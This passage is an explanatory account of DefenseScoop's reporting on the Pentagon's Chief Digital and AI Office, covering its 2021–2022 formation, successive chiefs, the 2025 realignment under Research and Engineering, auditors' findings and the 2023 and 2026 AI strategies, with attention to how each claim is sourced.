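# DefenseScoop's reporting on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office

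## The news site and the office it covers

DefenseScoop is an American trade news site that covers how the US Defense Department buys, builds and uses technology. Since its launch in September 2022, it has regularly reported on the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data, analytics and artificial intelligence. The department formed the CDAO from four older bodies in 2021 and 2022, and moved it under the department's research chief in August 2025. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the new name doesn't reflect a technical advance.

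Other journalists rely on the site for news about the office. When the deputy secretary of defense ordered the 2025 move in an internal memo, Breaking Defense (2025), a competing trade outlet, credited DefenseScoop with reporting it first.

### The publisher and its reporters

Scoop News Group (2022), a media company that covers technology in the public sector, announced DefenseScoop on September 13, 2022, during a week of defense conferences it was hosting. Goldy Kamali, the company's founder and chief executive, called it the only defense publication in the country devoted solely to innovation and technology. The company intended the site for readers ranging from rank-and-file IT staff to the Pentagon's political leaders, as well as the firms that supply them. Billy Mitchell, editor-in-chief of the company's older site FedScoop, took the same post at DefenseScoop. Jon Harper became managing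 editor, and Brandi Vincent and Mark Pomerleau were the first defense reporters.

The CDAO is older than DefenseScoop, so FedScoop published the first stories about it. Some are now in DefenseScoop's archive, including *New DOD Chief Digital and AI Office to start work*, which Jackson Barnett wrote for FedScoop in January 2022, more than seven months before DefenseScoop opened. *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*, which introduced the first leadership team that June, is on FedScoop's site.

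Vincent wrote most of what followed. Her DefenseScoop biography lists earlier jobs at the government technology site Nextgov, at Snapchat and at NBC, and the prize for best new journalist at the 2024 Defence Media Awards. Because she is the main reporter on the subject, background paragraphs recur from story to story in almost the same words. Repetition of a fact across DefenseScoop articles is therefore not independent confirmation, since the fact may have a single origin.

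Scoop News Group makes its money from advertising, events and sponsored articles. Its corporate page invites companies to "promote your brand on our award-winning news sites." For the launch week in 2022, it advertised more than 40 events and over 10,000 attendees. It gives the annual DefenseScoop 50 awards to people inside and outside the military who work on defense technology. The officials and contractors in the news stories thus belong to the same community as the speakers and award winners at the company's events. At the launch, Kamali mentioned "long-standing friendships" with defense leaders.

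DefenseScoop labels sponsored articles and states that the company and its subsidiary SNG Content Studio write them in consultation with a paying sponsor, and that the newsroom is not involved. Two of these articles came from the contractor GDIT's "Battlespace of the Future" summit, where Mitchell sat on panels with military officers and industry executives. These two appear under the heading "Insights", which is the quickest way to tell them from news.

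### How the department formed the office

Before 2022, four bodies inside the department shared the work on data and AI:

- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), founded in June 2018, developed AI and moved it into operational use. It also coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains. Its early projects included predictive maintenance and disaster relief.
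- The Defense Digital Service took on projects that needed to move quickly, and was good at attracting technical talent from outside, Federal News Network reported in June 2022.
- The chief data officer had the legal duty of making common, usable data sets available across the department.
- Advana was a large platform for storing and analyzing the department's data. It belonged to the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, and supplied data for the audit of the department's accounts.

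In December 2021, a senior defense official told reporters that the department had set up JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the data officer to work "as if the others don't exist." As a result, said the official, whom Federal News Network (2021) did not name, the three did not combine their work, and nobody could spot where their efforts overlapped or left gaps. The article also raised the concern that a new office above the Defense Digital Service would take away its independence. The service reported directly to the secretary of defense, and its leaders tended to think this let it work fast. The official said the CDAO would not be "a management layer", though Hicks's memo did put a new supervisor between the service and the secretary.

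Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary and the department's second-ranking official, signed that founding memo on December 8, 2021. The department later attached it to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), a second memo from Hicks. In the first memo, she created the post of chief digital and AI officer, reporting directly to her, with the office to start work on February 1, 2022 and be fully operational by June 1. The new office would replace JAIC, while the Defense Digital Service would continue under the new officer. A 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks and computing. Hicks could therefore only order the data officer to be "operationally aligned" with the new office and, in February, ask for draft legislation to change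 the reporting line.

Accounts differ on when JAIC itself came under the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service says it moved out from under the chief information officer with the December 2021 memo. Barnett's article, written at the time, says Congress made that change earlier, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. Barnett's version fits the memo better, since Hicks cited the law on JAIC "as amended" when she described the reporting line.

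On February 1, the day the office began work, Hicks added Advana, which the December memo had not mentioned. She also named John Sherman, then the chief information officer, as the office's acting head. In late April the department chose Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-share company Lyft and had never worked at the Pentagon. Colin Demarest, then at the trade outlet C4ISRNET, reported that the office reached full operation on June 1, as planned. A spokesperson told FedScoop the same day that the four bodies had fully merged and that the department would retire their old names, except for product names.

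The department itself set the "full operation" milestone and declared it met. The spokesperson also told FedScoop that the office aimed to finish moving staff and resources by October 1. The formal charter took much longer. Hicks had asked for a draft by June 1, 2022, and she approved the finished directive on November 18, 2024.

Some later stories name a fifth predecessor. In August 2025 MeriTalk, another government technology outlet, included Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder program for AI, among the programs that went into the office. The 2022 accounts by FedScoop and Demarest do not support this. Both list four bodies, as does the CDAO's history on its own website, and DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025) lists the same four. In June 2022 Project Maven was moving to a different agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according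 to Federal News Network. However, its chief, Joe Larson, left to become a deputy at the CDAO, and the office later managed the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and intelligence. Either link could explain why later stories include Maven.

### What the office was supposed to do

In her February 2022 memo, Hicks gave the office four main jobs. It was to lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and to remove barriers to their adoption in the rest of the department. It was also to build shared infrastructure and services, so that each military service or command would not have to start from scratch. Finally, it was to identify proven digital and AI tools and spread them more widely, while keeping some technical staff free to help in a crisis.

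Along with these jobs, the chief digital and AI officer got the power to access all of the department's data, use special hiring rules and ask other offices to waive regulations that stood in the way of digital projects. The office also inherited JAIC's purchasing authority. Together, these powers made it more than an advisory staff. Because the office writes the rules for AI, runs platforms and signs contracts, DefenseScoop's coverage of it ranges across policy, personnel and money.

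A separate memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), set the boundary between the CDAO and the chief information officer. In it, Hicks left the information officer in charge of core infrastructure (cybersecurity, cloud computing, data transport and networks). The CDAO would help decide what that infrastructure had to be able to do, and would set policy for the data, analytics and AI running on it. For an AI tool that helps plan supply deliveries, the information officer would be responsible for the network and cloud it runs on, and the CDAO for the policy on the tool and the data it uses. The senior official who briefed reporters in 2021 described the split as standard practice in industry.

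Even specialist outlets found the arrangement confusing. GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer* opened by mistakenly stating that the chief information officer would now report to the new officer. Hicks had aligned the work of the chief *data* officer with the CDAO, and even that official kept reporting through the chief information officer.

She also divided responsibility for AI between the CDAO and Research and Engineering, the office of the under secretary who is the department's chief technology officer. Research and Engineering would lead AI policy from basic research through developmental prototypes, and the CDAO would lead adoption from "operational prototyping" onward. A promising tool therefore had to pass from one office to the other partway through development. The CDAO would also lead policy on responsible AI and on AI assurance, the work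 of checking that AI systems perform as they should.

The office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), replaced these memos. It made the chief digital and AI officer the department's chief data officer as well, which ended the split reporting line of 2022. The chief information officer kept a separate role, with the CDAO advising on technology budgets and on the security measures that AI systems need. Under the charter, the chief digital and AI officer also "obtains release authority for all public affairs activities" in the office's field, including press releases, media engagements and web content. Official information about the CDAO therefore passes through a clearance process before reporters see it.

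### The evidence behind the stories

DefenseScoop's coverage draws on unnamed officials, leaked documents, published policy, audits, budget papers and contract notices. Readers can usually tell from the wording which kind of source supports a claim.

Phrases such as "sources said" and "DefenseScoop has learned" point to unnamed people. The more useful stories include the number of sources and why they would not be named. In January 2026, for instance, DefenseScoop attributed news of a likely appointment to three sources who wanted anonymity until leadership announced it. For leaked documents, the site uses "viewed" and "obtained". In ordinary newsroom usage, "obtained" means that the reporter has a copy, while "viewed" means only that the reporter saw the document. The 2025 article on the former Army AI leader relied on an internal email "viewed by DefenseScoop", while *Feinberg orders major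 shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* relied on a memo the site had "obtained".

Anonymous officials sometimes speak with the department's consent, as the official who explained the merger in 2021 did in an arranged briefing. Others speak for themselves, and both kinds can appear in one article. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* cites unnamed current and former officials who spoke for themselves, one of whom called the organization "clearly in crisis". It also cites "a defense official" who defended the organization on the institution's behalf, in the language of a prepared statement.

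Published policy and audits are easier to check because the story names a document that anyone can open, such as a strategy, a numbered directive like the 2024 charter, or a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Statements from spokespeople are also official, but readers can consult only the statement itself, and it can be wrong. Vincent (2024) updated an article about a departing acquisition chief after a Pentagon spokesman wrote in to correct a CDAO statement to the site that had misdescribed the official's next job.

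Dollar figures tied to a fiscal year usually come from budget papers, and a contract's value or ceiling from a notice to industry. Such stories often begin with a single line in a long document. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* began with a remark in the fiscal 2026 budget materials that the office's technology directorate "no longer exists or manages resources." According to the same materials, the directorate was allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official confirmed the closure but would not explain where the staff and money had gone.

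Many articles mix types of evidence, so the sourcing has to be judged claim by claim. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, relied on one anonymous source to report that the director of the Maven Smart System program had left the post, which Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm. The complaint that the office had become less open came from Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official quoted by name. Readers could check for themselves that the office's leadership page now listed only two people.

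## What officials and leaked documents revealed about leadership and reorganization

Four permanent chiefs led the CDAO between June 2022 and November 2026: Craig Martell until April 2024, Radha Plumb until January 2025, Douglas Matty from April to December 2025, and Cameron Stanley from January 2026. Deputies led the office between permanent chiefs. DefenseScoop reported several of these changes before the department announced them, based on unnamed officials or internal messages. Its reports of who was arriving or leaving mostly proved correct, but its sources' accounts of why people left and what leaders planned next are harder to check.

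### Craig Martell and the staff survey

Martell came from industry. Before Lyft, he worked on machine learning at Dropbox and LinkedIn, and he had taught computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he had tenure and studied how computers handle human language, according to DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart*. Three days into the job, his two priorities were improving the experience of the department's computer users and providing AI products that matched the needs of combatant commanders, the officers who direct US military operations, according to GovCIO's *DOD CDAO Top Goals Include Improving User Experience, JADC2*.

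By December 2022, Martell had changed his mind about what the office was for. He told a conference in Texas that it had first expected to produce tools for government staff to build AI models, but he now wanted it to build "the scaffolding that goes around the model", starting with high-quality data (Defense News, *Pentagon’s AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO’s Martell says*, 2022). He called this approach a "hierarchy of needs", with data at the bottom, analytics above it and AI on top. Most of the AI requests he received needed only "clean data and a dashboard", he said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CDAO Sets Sights on JADC2, Normalizing Data*. Commanders wanted to know where their people and tanks were and whether the tanks were ready to use.

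He still argued this in February 2024, when he told DefenseScoop and other media that delivering AI before the data, staff and governance were ready would produce only "stovepipe solutions", meaning systems that serve one unit and don't connect to other units' systems.

Martell was wary of generative AI. In May 2023 he described ChatGPT as a perfect tool for disinformation because it writes so fluently that "you believe it even when it's wrong", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023). That August his office took charge of Task Force Lima, a department-wide group that would examine generative AI and recommend responsible ways to use it, as CDAO (2023) announced. At DEF CON, a hacker convention held that month, he warned against using language models without an effective way to validate their output, according to The Decoder's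 *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. The article's headline overstates his warning by suggesting that he opposed the technology outright.

The narrower version fits what he told a House subcommittee in March 2024. Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) reported his testimony that the danger was the "very high cognitive load" of checking a model's answers. At the same hearing, he rejected the claim that whichever country gets AI first will win. In remarks that The Washington Times (2024) published, he said AI was "neither a panacea nor is it a Pandora's box" and that officials should judge it one use at a time.

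Martell made all of these statements in public. The most damaging evidence about his tenure came from inside the office. In May 2023 DefenseScoop obtained slides from an all-hands meeting on May 10, which showed how CDAO employees had answered the Pulse Survey, a department-wide staff questionnaire that they were taking for the first time. The office had converted the answers into net scores, subtracting the percentage of negative responses from the percentage of positive ones. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel* (2023) gave these results:

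| Category | CDAO | Department average |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | −17 | 25 |
| Engagement | 27 | 55 |
| Culture | 49 | 61 |
| Enablement | 56 | 54 |

No other part of the department had a negative score in any category. The article describes −17 as an "average rating", but it is more precisely a net score, meaning that negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 17 percentage points. That score could come from a workforce that was 58 percent negative and 41 percent positive, or from one that was 20 percent negative, 3 percent positive and otherwise neutral.

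Martell confirmed the leaked leadership score by email. He added that nearly the entire workforce had responded, so a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to explain the result. The leadership questions covered how well information flowed and whether leaders acted early on problems. Martell acknowledged weaknesses in both and pointed to turnover and the strain of merging four organizations. One survey can't separate the effects of the merger from those of his management, especially with no earlier score to compare. He promised training for supervisors, biweekly updates to staff, a summer retreat and three internal surveys a year. DefenseScoop's report on his departure ten months later gives no newer score.

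On June 12, 2023, Representatives Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee that covers defense technology, asked Martell for a briefing by the end of the month. They wanted to know how he would settle the office's structure, clarify who did what and improve communication with staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Bipartisan lawmakers seek briefing on CDAO’s efforts to address low workforce morale* (2023). They wrote that the office had the lowest scores in the department, which was an overstatement because its enablement score was slightly above average.

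Martell told the subcommittee at the March 2024 hearing that consolidating offices and choosing where to spend resources had antagonized some people, The Washington Times reported. He also said his team had put execution ahead of communication while it was getting established.

Martell was already leaving by then. On March 14, DefenseScoop had reported, citing several unnamed current and former officials, that he was about to leave, and the department confirmed it the same day. The department gave no reason for the departure, which C4ISRNET's *Martell, Lyft exec turned Pentagon AI boss, leaving job in April* called "unexpected". In a statement to DefenseScoop, Martell presented the job as done, saying he had come to set up the office and it now had a strategy, plans for carrying it out and a working structure. None of these accounts links his exit to the survey.

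### Plumb, Matty and the departures of 2025

His successor, Radha Plumb, knew the Pentagon better. She was the deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and had worked at Google and on the National Security Council (Breaking Defense, *Radha Plumb named new Pentagon CDAO as Martell exits in April*). In May 2024 she said she planned to sustain and mature the progress the office had made (Clark, 2024, *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides in Delivering Capabilities*). Task Force Lima closed that December. The office set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to test the uses the task force had identified, working with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military (CDAO, *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*).

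Plumb left in January 2025, and her deputy, Margie Palmieri, ran the office during the change of administration. Matty, a West Point graduate with 30 years in the Army, took over in April. Within weeks, current and former officials were telling DefenseScoop about an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff. The site named several who had gone:

- Garrett Berntsen, deputy for mission analytics
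- Bonnie Evangelista, acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance
- Jock Padgett, deputy for advanced command and control
- Matt Strohmeyer, who led the Global Information Dominance Experiments
- Jennifer Hay, director of the Defense Digital Service, along with her team

Social media posts and public reports corroborated these departures, and the office's website listed fewer and fewer leaders. An organization chart that CDAO (2025) drew up in February includes mission analytics, acquisition and assurance, advanced command and control, and the Defense Digital Service, so the people leaving had run substantial parts of the organization.

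The total number of people who left the office is unknown. When DefenseScoop asked, a spokesperson did not disclose how many of the office's employees had accepted the administration's offers to resign early. A defense official said only that the Defense Department had approved about 22,000 people department-wide for the first round. The official described many of the personnel changes as "continuous improvements" that matched staff to the office's functions.

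The unnamed sources said the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had called to ask for their views of the office's leadership and culture. They were well placed to see which colleagues had left and how the mood had changed, but less able to know what the department's top leaders had decided. People who leave an office unhappy may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who are content to stay.

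An unnamed defense official told DefenseScoop on the record that Palmieri would leave in August after more than three years as principal deputy. *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub* describes her as one of the office's first employees, so the office lost much of its institutional memory when she left. The department also abolished the office's technology directorate that year.

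Emil Michael, the under secretary for Research and Engineering, finally acknowledged the loss of talent in December 2025, four months after taking charge of the CDAO. He said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* that the office had once had excitement around it and great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left". He was trying to "rebuild talent" and set aside time every week, on "recruiting Tuesdays", to call and interview candidates, according to Vincent (2025) in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*.

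Michael confirmed the departures that the anonymous sources had described, but gave a different cause. In May, one of the officials had blamed the administration's workforce cuts as well as personal choice, while Michael blamed slow progress, which mostly predated him. He told DefenseScoop that he had arrived only on May 20, after the site had published its story on the exodus, and knew the office's earlier history "from the outside". His account is therefore weaker evidence of why people had left by then than of how hard it was to replace them.

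Several of the May sources also suggested that leaders were exploring a merger of the CDAO with other organizations, including the Defense Innovation Unit. No such merger followed. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Michael became the unit's acting director later in 2025. The department then put both organizations in a single group under him, but the unit kept its own director. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* named Owen West to that job and announced Stanley's appointment to the CDAO. This doesn't prove the sources wrong, since they said only that leaders were considering a merger, and they may have heard an early version of this plan.

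### The August 2025 memo

On August 14, 2025, a memo from Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg gave Research and Engineering "authority, direction, and control" over the office. The chief digital and AI officer would now report to Michael instead of Feinberg. An anonymous source gave DefenseScoop a copy of the memo the next day, after others had alerted the site to it. This is the best-supported leak about the office, because a defense official then acknowledged that the memo was genuine and CDAO (2025) announced the realignment on its website on August 20.

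Feinberg gave Michael 60 days, until October 13, to deliver an AI strategy for the department with measurable outcomes and a named person accountable for each project. Michael had 120 days, until December 12, to recommend a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, including who should run them, what they would cost to sustain and when they would be fully operational. He was also to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, within 120 days according to DefenseScoop or three months according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*.

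The CDAO was to supply the data, cost estimates and workforce information for this work. Michael would report to Feinberg every month.

The department released the AI strategy in January 2026, three months after the deadline, although Michael may have delivered it internally before then. The department also turned Advana into the War Data Platform and split it into three parts. In March 2026, Feinberg ordered leaders to make Maven a program of record.

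### Was the move a demotion?

On paper, the memo demoted the office. The chief digital and AI officer previously had the same boss as the head of Research and Engineering, but now reported to the head of Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", and DefenseScoop later wrote in its own voice that Feinberg had "effectively demoted" the office. The disagreement is over whether the lower rank would slow the military's use of AI.

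Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven and then the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the deputy secretary sends the military a "loud and clear" message: "This isn't a priority." He thought AI was still new to most of the force and needed a champion near the top. He also pointed out that the memo left out the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which had been testing its tools in the field.

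A week after the memo, Plumb made a more practical argument with Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025). They wrote that the office existed to get stalled prototypes into everyday use, and that putting it under a research organization would suggest AI was still an experiment. They argued that the office's projects would also have to go through the department's normal administrative and budget process. Their example was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the plan to link the military's sensors, weapons and commanders into one network. Under the CDAO's leadership, it had reached a first working version in 18 months and global deployment six months later.

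Their concern had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which had also once reported to Research and Engineering. Senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. When the department grouped the unit under Michael, it described the two as "operationally aligned", the phrase Hicks had used in 2021 to work around a similar law on the chief data officer.

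Officials answered that the move would add no new layers of review and would connect AI work "from laboratory to battlefield". They had a reasonable point about the old handover between Research and Engineering and the CDAO, since one official was now responsible for both stages. An unnamed former official told Breaking Defense that the change could be beneficial if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work, but worried that a research office was the wrong place for something that needed rapid deployment.

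Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had made AI "more prominent" and let his office work faster. His most concrete example was that the office no longer had to run its own business operations. The launch of GenAI.mil in December 2025, less than four months after the memo, also supports his claim. Speaking to reporters that month, however, Michael attributed the faster pace to enormous improvements in commercial AI since the office began and to people being used to it. He wanted to give it to as many as three million users and let them learn by using it, a much less cautious approach than Martell's.

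Everyone quoted by name in this dispute had a stake in it. Plumb had run the office when it reported directly to the deputy secretary, and Shanahan had led one of its predecessors, but neither could see how the new arrangement worked day to day. Mapes could, but he worked for Michael. What happens to the links with the combatant commands would be better evidence than their statements. In August 2026, a Pentagon official did not directly answer when DefenseScoop asked whether all of the commands could get the latest technology through Maven.

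### Stanley and the renaming

Matty was chief for eight months. In December 2025 DefenseScoop reported that he was leaving for Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense shield, and that the department had notified Congress. Mapes became acting chief. The following month, DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO* cited three unnamed sources who said Stanley, an executive at Amazon Web Services, was the frontrunner for the job. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment less than a week later, on January 12, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*. Stanley had worked on Project Maven in 2021 and 2022.

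By September 2026 the office appeared to have a full leadership team again, with nine people named on its *Leadership* page. Three were deputies for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work, the same categories Michael had outlined to reporters the previous December. Another was Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, the program director for the Maven Smart System.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported Solsbury's arrival in August. Unnamed sources said she was working on a plan to combine Maven with another CDAO system in a new command-and-control program. The department's official response was vaguer, saying it was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". The leadership page confirmed her appointment but not the plan.

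The office's name changed on November 13, after a September presidential order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office got a new logo and moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. Stanley stayed in charge, and the department promised that programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America.

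By November 24, the new website's leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes. The other seven names were gone, including the chief of staff, the policy deputy and the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform. Basic details about the office's priorities and structure were also missing, Vincent reported, and Pentagon spokespeople would not provide an updated list of leaders.

This makes it difficult to check a single unnamed source's claim that Solsbury no longer directs the Maven program. Her absence from the website is weak evidence, because the redesign removed six other officials at the same time. The source also suggested that several other senior jobs were empty, which could explain the shorter list, but so could a decision to publish less. DefenseScoop's earlier scoops about Martell and Stanley each had several sources, and the department confirmed them within days. This time,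 spokespeople neither confirmed that Solsbury had left nor named anyone else as director.

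## What published strategies promised and auditors found

The Defense Department issued two AI strategies between November 2023 and January 2026. Under both, the department was to adopt commercial AI quickly. The first made responsible AI the top layer of the plan, while the second redefined the term to mean truthful models that companies don't restrict beyond what the law requires.

A strategy is good evidence of what leaders wanted, but not of what staff then did. Audits are better evidence of that, although the auditors who looked at the CDAO mostly read documents and questioned officials, and did not test AI systems themselves.

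### The 2023 strategy and its late paperwork

Hicks published the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) on November 2, 2023. It replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 data strategy. The overall aim was "decision advantage", which meant helping commanders and managers make good decisions faster than an opponent could. Six goals supported it:

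- improve the quality and availability of data
- deliver analytics and AI for both office work and military operations
- strengthen governance and remove policy barriers
- invest in computing infrastructure that works across the department
- build partnerships with industry, universities, other agencies and allies
- hire, train and keep more digital staff

The strategy named no flagship projects. It included the "hierarchy of needs" that Martell had been describing since 2022. The only change was that the top layer was now "Responsible AI", meaning AI that the department designs and uses according to its ethical principles.

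The CDAO was to lead the work through the CDAO Council, a committee of senior officials from across the department, and review the strategy every year. Each component (a military service, command or agency) had 60 days to name an office to carry out the strategy, but could adapt the work to its own data and missions. The CDAO and the components would agree on performance measures later, so the strategy itself gave outsiders very little to measure.

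Martell told reporters that "iterative" guidance on carrying out the strategy would follow in the next few months, DefenseScoop reported. The guidance would be looser than usual because the services had "wildly different needs". Hicks told the site that the strategy was "a key piece" of making the military "AI-ready" by 2025, a target that an outside commission had set.

A year later, the DoD Inspector General (2024), the department's internal watchdog, reviewed what had happened to the guidance as part of an evaluation of the office's "Artificial Intelligence Governance and Acquisition Process". The evaluators had planned to examine both how the CDAO made policy and how it bought AI. They found enough problems with policy that they left purchasing for a possible later study, so the report has no findings on acquisition despite its title.

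As of June 2024, the implementation plan and the office's charter were still drafts, and the charter was two years late. More than 60 official documents still listed one of the CDAO's four predecessors as their owner, and the CDAO's draft policies dealt with only six of them. The CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, although Hicks had tried to settle the boundary between them in 2022.

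The CDAO disputed the finding about the plan. John Turner, its acting policy deputy, replied that the office had already emailed implementation guidance to data leaders and was following it, and that no formal signature was needed. In his letter, he dated the email to March 2023, eight months before the strategy came out. He probably meant March 2024, the date given in follow-up notes to an earlier GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If so, working guidance went out roughly when Martell had said it would, and the dispute was over whether an unsigned document counted. The DoD Inspector General closed the recommendation about the plan after receiving a final version. Hicks approved the charter four days after the report came out.

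The evaluators concluded that the department "may not be effectively implementing" AI. They based this on the missing documents and on interviews in four Pentagon offices, and did not measure how well any AI project was going. Turner conceded that the claim was "credible" on policy, but denied that the lack of a traditional implementation plan was a cause.

GAO made seven recommendations in March 2022 and has since closed six of them as implemented. A recommendation could be closed this way without the department doing exactly what GAO had asked. For example, GAO asked for performance indicators and closed that recommendation because the 2023 strategy and its guidance described a process for developing them. GAO also asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, an AI development platform, and closed that recommendation after the department dropped the platform in favor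 of alternatives.

The seventh recommendation, that the department define who does what when its organizations work together on AI, is still open. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

### Counting the AI workforce

The strategy aimed to hire and keep more digital staff, but six weeks after its release, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had described the relevant types of work but hadn't assigned anyone to label positions in the personnel systems or set a timetable for doing it.

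GAO recommended that the department make someone responsible for finishing this work, set a timeline, and bring its personnel plan into line with its other plans. The department only partly agreed with each recommendation and argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* covered both the findings and the department's objections.

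An occupational series is a job category such as "computer scientist", while a work role is a set of tasks that people in several categories might perform. The difference affects the count because some computer scientists never work on AI and some people in other categories do. GAO rejected the criticism, saying the department hadn't explained where the confusion lay.

As of September 2025, GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. The department had planned to label its AI positions by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money. Without a reliable count, the department would have difficulty saying how much AI expertise it lost when staff left in 2025.

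### The 2026 strategy

Vincent previewed the next strategy in DefenseScoop in December 2025, after Michael met reporters. Michael described three kinds of use for AI: making office staff more efficient, analyzing more of the intelligence that satellites and other sources collect, and supporting warfighting through logistics, planning and simulation. CDAO engineers would work directly with users. He didn't explain how the office's existing deals with AI companies fit into the plan.

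The preview was accurate but incomplete. Hegseth signed the strategy on January 9, 2026, and announced it three days later. Its projects fell into the same three categories, but Michael had not hinted at the new approach to responsible AI in his published remarks.

In the six-page memo, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the department's secondary name, Hegseth ordered it to become an "AI-first" force. He named seven "pace-setting projects":

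| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years" |
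| Intelligence | Project Grant | Make deterrence more "dynamic", a goal the memo barely explains |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | Work out how to deploy AI agents quickly and securely in office work |

Accountability was much tighter than in 2023. Each project would have a single leader, though the memo named none, and would report progress monthly to the deputy secretary and Michael. Users had to see a first demonstration within six months, by July 9. The CDAO had to get the newest commercial models to the department within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael could waive any requirement that wasn't set by law.

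Most of these commitments have a date or a number, so they are easier to check than the 2023 goals. But many reward speed. Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "deployment velocity" measures for the projects, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also asked for measures of how much AI systems help the mission, but his memo gives no minimum standard for accuracy or reliability. A project could meet its deadline with a tool that often gives wrong answers. Hegseth openly accepted that kind of risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

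In his section on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and tells the department to use models whose makers don't restrict lawful military applications. The CDAO had until April 9 to create tests of a model's objectivity. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had until July 8 to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The CDAO also had to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

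DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) reported these orders along with Hegseth's speech at a SpaceX site in Texas, where he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the law. The article contrasted this approach with Biden-era policies, which had barred national security agencies from using AI in ways that could have unintended consequences.

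The two strategies differ sharply on responsible AI but are closer on speed. In 2023, the Department of Defense already wanted deployment times "measured in hours or days" and planned to manage risk through constant updates instead of "flawless forecasting". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted this shared emphasis and found the new strategy much more specific about how to achieve speed. It also noted that the memo leaves out ethical use. It mistakenly said the contract order was directed to the under secretary for Research and Engineering, while DefenseScoop named the right official.

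### From ethical principles to a toolkit

The work that Hegseth was redefining began in February 2020, when the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI:

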